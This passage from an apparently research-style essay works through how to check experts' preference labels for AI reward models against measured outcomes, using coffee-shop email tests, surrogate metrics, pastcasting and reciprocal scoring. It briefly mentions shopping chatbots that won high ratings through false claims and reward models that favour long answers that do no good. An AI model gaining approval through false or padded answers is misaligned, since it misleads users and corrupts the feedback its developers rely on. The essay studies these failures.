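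Even then, the better answer does not always get the better result. Suppose that 6% of customers would order after the better email and 5% after the worse one, and that every order is equally profitable. With 67 customers per email, the shop can expect about four orders from the better email and three from the worse one. The better email gets more orders only about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

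Let a be the probability that the expert picks the better answer, and q the probability that the better answer shows the better result. The expert's pick matches the result if she is right and the result is too, or if both are wrong. The expected agreement between her labels and the results is therefore

$$P = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

An expert who is right 70% of the time agrees with the results only 54% of the time if q is 0.6 (0.42 + 0.12). A researcher who didn't allow for the noise would conclude that she is hardly better than a coin. To recover her true accuracy, the researcher solves the equation for a:

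$$a = \frac{P + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

Here that gives (0.54 + 0.6 − 1)/0.2, or 0.7.

The same division by 2q − 1 magnifies any error in P. For a test at the 5% level (two-sided) with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from guessing, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{P(1-P)}}{P - 0.5}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 1,220 pairs when P is 0.54, compared with about 47 if q were 1 and P were 0.7. With 1,220 pairs, the expert's recovered accuracy could still be anywhere from 56% to 84%. The table shows how testing each email on more customers changes the numbers for the 70% expert.

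| Customers per email | q | Expected agreement (P) | Pairs needed | Customers needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1,220 | 163,000 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 185 | 185,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 50 | 500,000 |

The first two designs need about the same number of customers, but the second needs less than a sixth as many expert labels. Expert time is expensive, so medium-sized tests are probably the best value. Fifty pairs would also be too few to cover many kinds of question.

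The researcher also needs to estimate q, the probability that a test result is correct. She can repeat each test on new customers and count how often the two results agree, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². The results agree 82% of the time if q is 0.9 but only 52% if q is 0.6, and she would need a great many repeats to distinguish 52% from 50%. The correction also assumes q is the same for every pair, but q is higher when the real difference is larger. Experts probably do better on those pairs too, so the corrected accuracy reflects their performance on those pairs more than on close ones.

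Noise affects the probabilities as well. If q is 0.6, an expert who is 90% sure that the discount is better should give it only a 58% chance of showing the higher profit (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Few experts will do this calculation, so the researcher should ask how sure they are that the discount is better and convert the answer. Even after conversion, the Brier scores will look poor. An expert who always knew the better answer would score 0.24 on these results, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

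Showing that an expert beats a simple rule takes more data than showing that she beats random guessing. Suppose the expert picks the better answer 70% of the time, the rule does so 60% of the time, and they disagree on 40% of pairs. The expert must then be right in 62.5% of the disagreements. Detecting this takes about 124 disagreements if the results are free of noise, and about 3,140 if q is 0.6. A random sample would need about 7,800 pairs to contain 3,140 disagreements, so the researcher seeks out disagreements from the start.

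### When only one answer can be acted on

A shop with 40 lapsed customers learns almost nothing by splitting them between two answers, and an owner who asks whether to move her roastery can't both move and stay. For questions like these, the researcher sees the result of only one answer, and should choose that answer at random. If the owners choose, they will pick the answer that suits their shop for reasons the researcher can't see, which is the problem of selective labels.

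About half of the shops will then act on the answer the experts preferred and half on the one they rejected. The researcher compares the two groups' average results. Suppose a campaign succeeds if it earns more than it cost within six months, and 55% of campaigns succeed with the preferred answer and 50% with the rejected one. Detecting that difference takes about 1,565 shops in each group.

The five-point gap measures how much good the experts' labels do, but not how often the experts are right. If their accuracy, a, is the same whether the real difference between answers is large or small, the expected gap is (2a − 1) × D, where D is the average real difference between the better and the worse answer. A five-point gap could come from experts who are right 70% of the time about answers that differ by 12.5 points, or from perfect experts judging answers that differ by 5. If the gap is zero,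 the experts may be guessing, or the answers may be equally good.

A single trial can score any number of judges. For each judge, the researcher sorts the shops by whether they acted on that judge's pick and compares the two groups again. This works even for a reward model trained after the trial, as long as its training data exclude the results, because the answers were chosen at random, independently of any judge's opinion. To compare two judges, she needs only the shops where the judges disagree.

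Some owners will ignore the answer they receive. The researcher should still count them in their assigned group, because owners who follow advice may run their shops better than those who don't. Including them shrinks the measured gap between the groups. If a fifth of the owners do something unrelated to either answer, the gap falls from five points to four, and she needs about 2,450 shops per group. She should also ask owners whether they followed the answer. Similarly, the browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues prompts users to say whether an earlier conversation influenced their decision.

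Many owners won't let a researcher pick their business strategy, but she could show both answers to everyone and tell only a random half which one the experts preferred. The bail trial had a similar design. The judge saw the risk score in 948 cases and not in 943 others. He went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. That left little room for the score to improve decisions, which helps explain why it didn't. A study that only tells owners which answer the experts preferred would have the same limit, so it would need a much larger sample than one that assigns each owner an answer.

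### Proxy outcomes and the test they must pass

Each result takes six months, and the outcomes that matter in medicine or pensions can take decades, so the researcher may want to use a proxy outcome, such as orders in the first week.

The proxy has to pass a strict test, which Prentice set out for clinical trials in 1989. Let T be the email, S the proxy, X what the shop knew about the customer beforehand, and Y the six-month profit. In the version that *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) uses, the condition is

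$$E[Y \mid T, S, X] = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

For first-week behavior to stand in for six-month profit, the email customers received must make no difference to their expected profit among those who behaved the same way that week. Suppose 8% of customers order within a week of getting the discount and 6% within a week of getting the news. If every first-week buyer brings in $40 over six months, the discount earns $3.20 per customer emailed and the news $2.40. But if discount buyers learn to wait for the next code and bring in only $25, the discount earns $2.00, less than the news. The first-week figures are the same in both cases, so they would favor the discount even when it earns less.

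Economists often combine several early measures into a "surrogate index". They use data on past customers to estimate how first-week behavior relates to six-month profit, then apply that estimate to the customers in the experiment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions this requires. The email must be assigned effectively at random, Prentice's condition must hold, and past customers who behaved the same way in the first week as customers in the study must go on to behave like them. The researcher controls only the random assignment. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* notes that Prentice's condition fails whenever a treatment affects the outcome through a channel that bypasses the proxy, which is common in practice. The researcher can check the condition directly only if she has the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people.

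She therefore has to follow some of the pairs for the full six months and see whether the proxy predicted the right winner. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an accurate prediction in one experiment does not guarantee accuracy in others, and proposes studying the errors across many trials.

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is still a short time, and it is easier to reach the same decision than to get the size of an effect right.

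They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the coffee shop, that would be first-week profit instead of clicks or opened emails.

Reversals were more common in a few areas, including pricing and content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality rules from its ranking system, including one against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's after three months. Preference labels may be prone to the same reversal, since false claims won shopping chatbots high ratings. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking proxies.

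### Using past cases

Researchers can also avoid the wait by using cases that have already resolved and hiding the results from the judge. FutureSearch, which enters a forecasting bot in tournaments, calls this "pastcasting". For the coffee study, the researcher could collect experiments that shops ran two years ago and ask experts which email won.

A marketing expert may already know the result of a famous campaign from reading about it, and a language model may remember it from training. The researcher can ask shops for unpublished results, hide names and dates, and drop cases that a rater recognizes. She can also compare a language model's accuracy on cases from before and after the end of its training data. If it is much better on the older ones, it probably remembers some of the answers. Past experiments can also be unrepresentative, since shops are more likely to have kept and published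 striking results than dull ones.

### Forecasting other forecasters

Some questions won't resolve in time for any study, and some never will. Tetlock and his colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for these questions. The organizer recruits two groups of skilled forecasters, keeps them apart, and pays each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to be careful and accurate, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth as well as she can.

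In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) discuss several ways this method can fail. Everyone might settle on the same lazy guess, because agreement earns the same score whether or not the answer is right. A forecaster who believes the other group is too optimistic will make her own forecast more optimistic. She will also ignore a relevant fact if she thinks nobody else knows it. Their remedy for this last problem is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But people who read the same sources miss the same things, so the real chance is higher.

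They tested the method in June 2021 by asking participants recruited online to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes on accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

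| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle forecast, the two scored groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the researchers also counted participants' low and high forecasts for each question (p = 0.03). The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, shows that reciprocal scoring works about as well as ordinary scoring, but not what happens when the panel is wrong.

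In their second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But the median forecast of deaths without any new policy was 280,000 for 2020, and the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams may still have ranked the policies correctly, and some later research supports parts of the ranking, but we can't conclude that from their agreement.

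Despite this risk, a good panel can be a better standard for measuring skill than a noisy outcome. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a study of 894 people in which comparing forecasters with their peers measured skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes. The formula for P shows why. If a panel picks the better email 85% of the time and a rater is right 70% of the time, she will agree with the panel in 64% of pairs. About 98 pairs are then enough to show that she isn't guessing, compared with 1,220 when she is scored against noisy sales results.

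This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent of the panel's. A rater who had picked up the panel's habits would agree with it every time and appear perfect, although she would be right only 85% of the time. Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful when the panel's members have proved accurate on pairs that did resolve. The researcher should keep adding such pairs without telling anyone which they are.

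### What to do with the scores

A developer could give more weight to raters who have predicted results well. This makes sense only if skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that it does in geopolitical forecasting. If raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for a rater with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)). This gives 0.85 to a rater who is right 70% of the time and 0.41 to one who is right 60% of the time, so one 70% rater slightly outweighs two 60% raters who disagree with her.

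Noisy outcomes make it hard to estimate a weight for each rater. After 100 pairs with q at 0.6, the margin of error on one rater's accuracy is about 49 percentage points, too wide to be useful. With q close to 1, it falls to about 9 points. A developer with noisy results should weight whole groups, such as marketing professionals or novices, or look for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review such signs, including behavior and agreement with peers, for tournaments whose questions take years to resolve.

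The scores can also correct an overconfident reward model. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of being better to answers that turn out to be better only 65% of the time. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 65% are 0.62, so dividing the gap between any two of its rewards by about 3.5 would correct its confidence at that level. This does not change which answer it prefers, so a model that prefers long answers that do no good will still prefer them, but less confidently. The correction is more useful if the developer makes it separately for each kind of question, since training can then rely less on the model where its preferences do not predict results.

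Finally, the developer can stop buying expert labels for questions on which the experts do no better than the rule or the language model. But if she tests ten kinds of question and the experts have no advantage on any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. She should confirm each apparent advantage on new pairs before she pays for labels on that kind of question.

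### Objections

Many preference labels express a value, not a prediction. If a rater marks a joke as offensive, no later event will prove her right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people often give ratings without holding a real opinion, and that this is common for the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from one dataset, the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

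An outcome study can't settle questions of value, but many preference labels combine a value with a prediction, and a researcher can score the prediction separately. For example, a coffee shop owner may care about profit and also about not annoying her customers. An expert can forecast the profit and how many people will unsubscribe from her emails, and the researcher can check both forecasts. The owner has to decide how much profit is worth one annoyed customer. When a label reflects only a value, the researcher can ask the rater the same question a month later, which tests whether her opinion is stable but not whether it is a good one.

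The owner's case also shows that measuring one outcome leaves others out. A rater who dislikes the discount because it hurts the brand would lose points in a study that counts six months' profit, even if she is right about the next five years. The researcher can name several outcomes in advance and report scores on each. If the experts beat the rule on all of them, the choice of outcome matters little. If they do better on profit but worse on unsubscribes, the developer has to decide which matters more. Each added outcome gives either side another chance to win by luck, so the researcher should say beforehand which one is the main test.

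A more serious limit is that researchers can't ethically test harmful answers. A researcher can randomize between two emails, or between two treatments that doctors consider equally reasonable, but she can't assign a patient to stop taking insulin. So she can only test pairs where experts are likely to find the choice hardest. A doctor who picks the better of two acceptable treatments 55% of the time may recognize a dangerous one nearly every time, but the study wouldn't measure that.

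Developers particularly need reliable labels for dangerous answers. Researchers can test some of these answers where they do no harm, for instance by running a suspicious program on an isolated computer. For others, they have to rely on records of what happened to people who made the mistake unprompted, or on experts' guesses about what would have happened. Shen and colleagues warn that experts may disagree in such guesses because nobody can know, not because some of them judged badly.

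The results also become outdated. If the researcher spends six months collecting pairs and waits six months for the profits, she will publish scores for answers that a year-old model wrote. Training on the labels makes this worse, because the new model will produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in the study. A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" might work while longer answers are more thorough and fail once every answer is long.

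The raters' skill may last longer than the scores of any particular model, since a person who understands what makes customers return can apply that to new answers. How well such skill transfers is uncertain even in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute cannot compare people's accuracy on short questions with their accuracy over five to eight years until its 2030 questions resolve. Until then, a developer who relies on validated labels needs to keep testing by having the same raters judge a fresh batch of pairs from each new model alongside some of the old pairs.
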